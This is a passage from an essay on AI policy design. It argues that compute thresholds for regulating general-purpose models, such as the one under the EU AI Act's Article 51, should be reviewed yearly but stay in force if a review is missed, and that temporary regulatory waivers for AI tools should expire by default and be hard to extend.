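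A computation threshold goes out of date much faster than a duty to report, so it should have a yearly review deadline, but it should stay in force if that deadline is missed. If the AI Act's threshold disappeared, the European Commission's text of Article 51 would still cover models with high-impact capabilities, but a few dozen officials would have to identify each one by evaluating it. Developers and regulators can at least use an imperfect figure as a starting point.

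The old figure should therefore stay until the updater chooses a new one, and the updater should have to publish an explanation every year. Keeping the old figure is also the most neutral fallback when people disagree about whether to raise or lower it, as they do about the EU's. A formula that changed the figure automatically would favour one side.

Arnold and Bernardo recommend using computation as a first filter and then testing what the models can do. With this approach, an outdated computation threshold does less harm if it is too low, because models with modest abilities can drop out at the second stage. The testing doesn't help if the threshold is too high, because models below it never reach that stage. A trigger would be most useful here, such as an incident, an alert from outside experts or an unexpectedly strong test result from a model that the rule does not cover.

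**A temporary waiver** should expire by default. Suppose a regulator lets a hospital use an AI diagnostic tool for six months before the developer has finished a required safety test, because the hospital is short of radiologists. If everyone forgets about the waiver, the duty to test applies again after six months. The hospital and the developer have good reasons to remember the expiry date, so an accidental lapse is unlikely.

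The bigger risk is that the regulator keeps extending the waiver. Each extension should require new evidence, such as the tool's error rate so far and the developer's progress on the test. Extending should take at least as much work as refusing, unlike in the Pentagon's procedure for its temporary memorandums. Breaking any required safeguard could also cancel the waiver, a condition O'Keefe suggests for approvals of risky government systems. Because a sudden withdrawal might harm patients whose scans are already in the queue, the waiver could let the hospital finish those cases after the end date but take no new ones.
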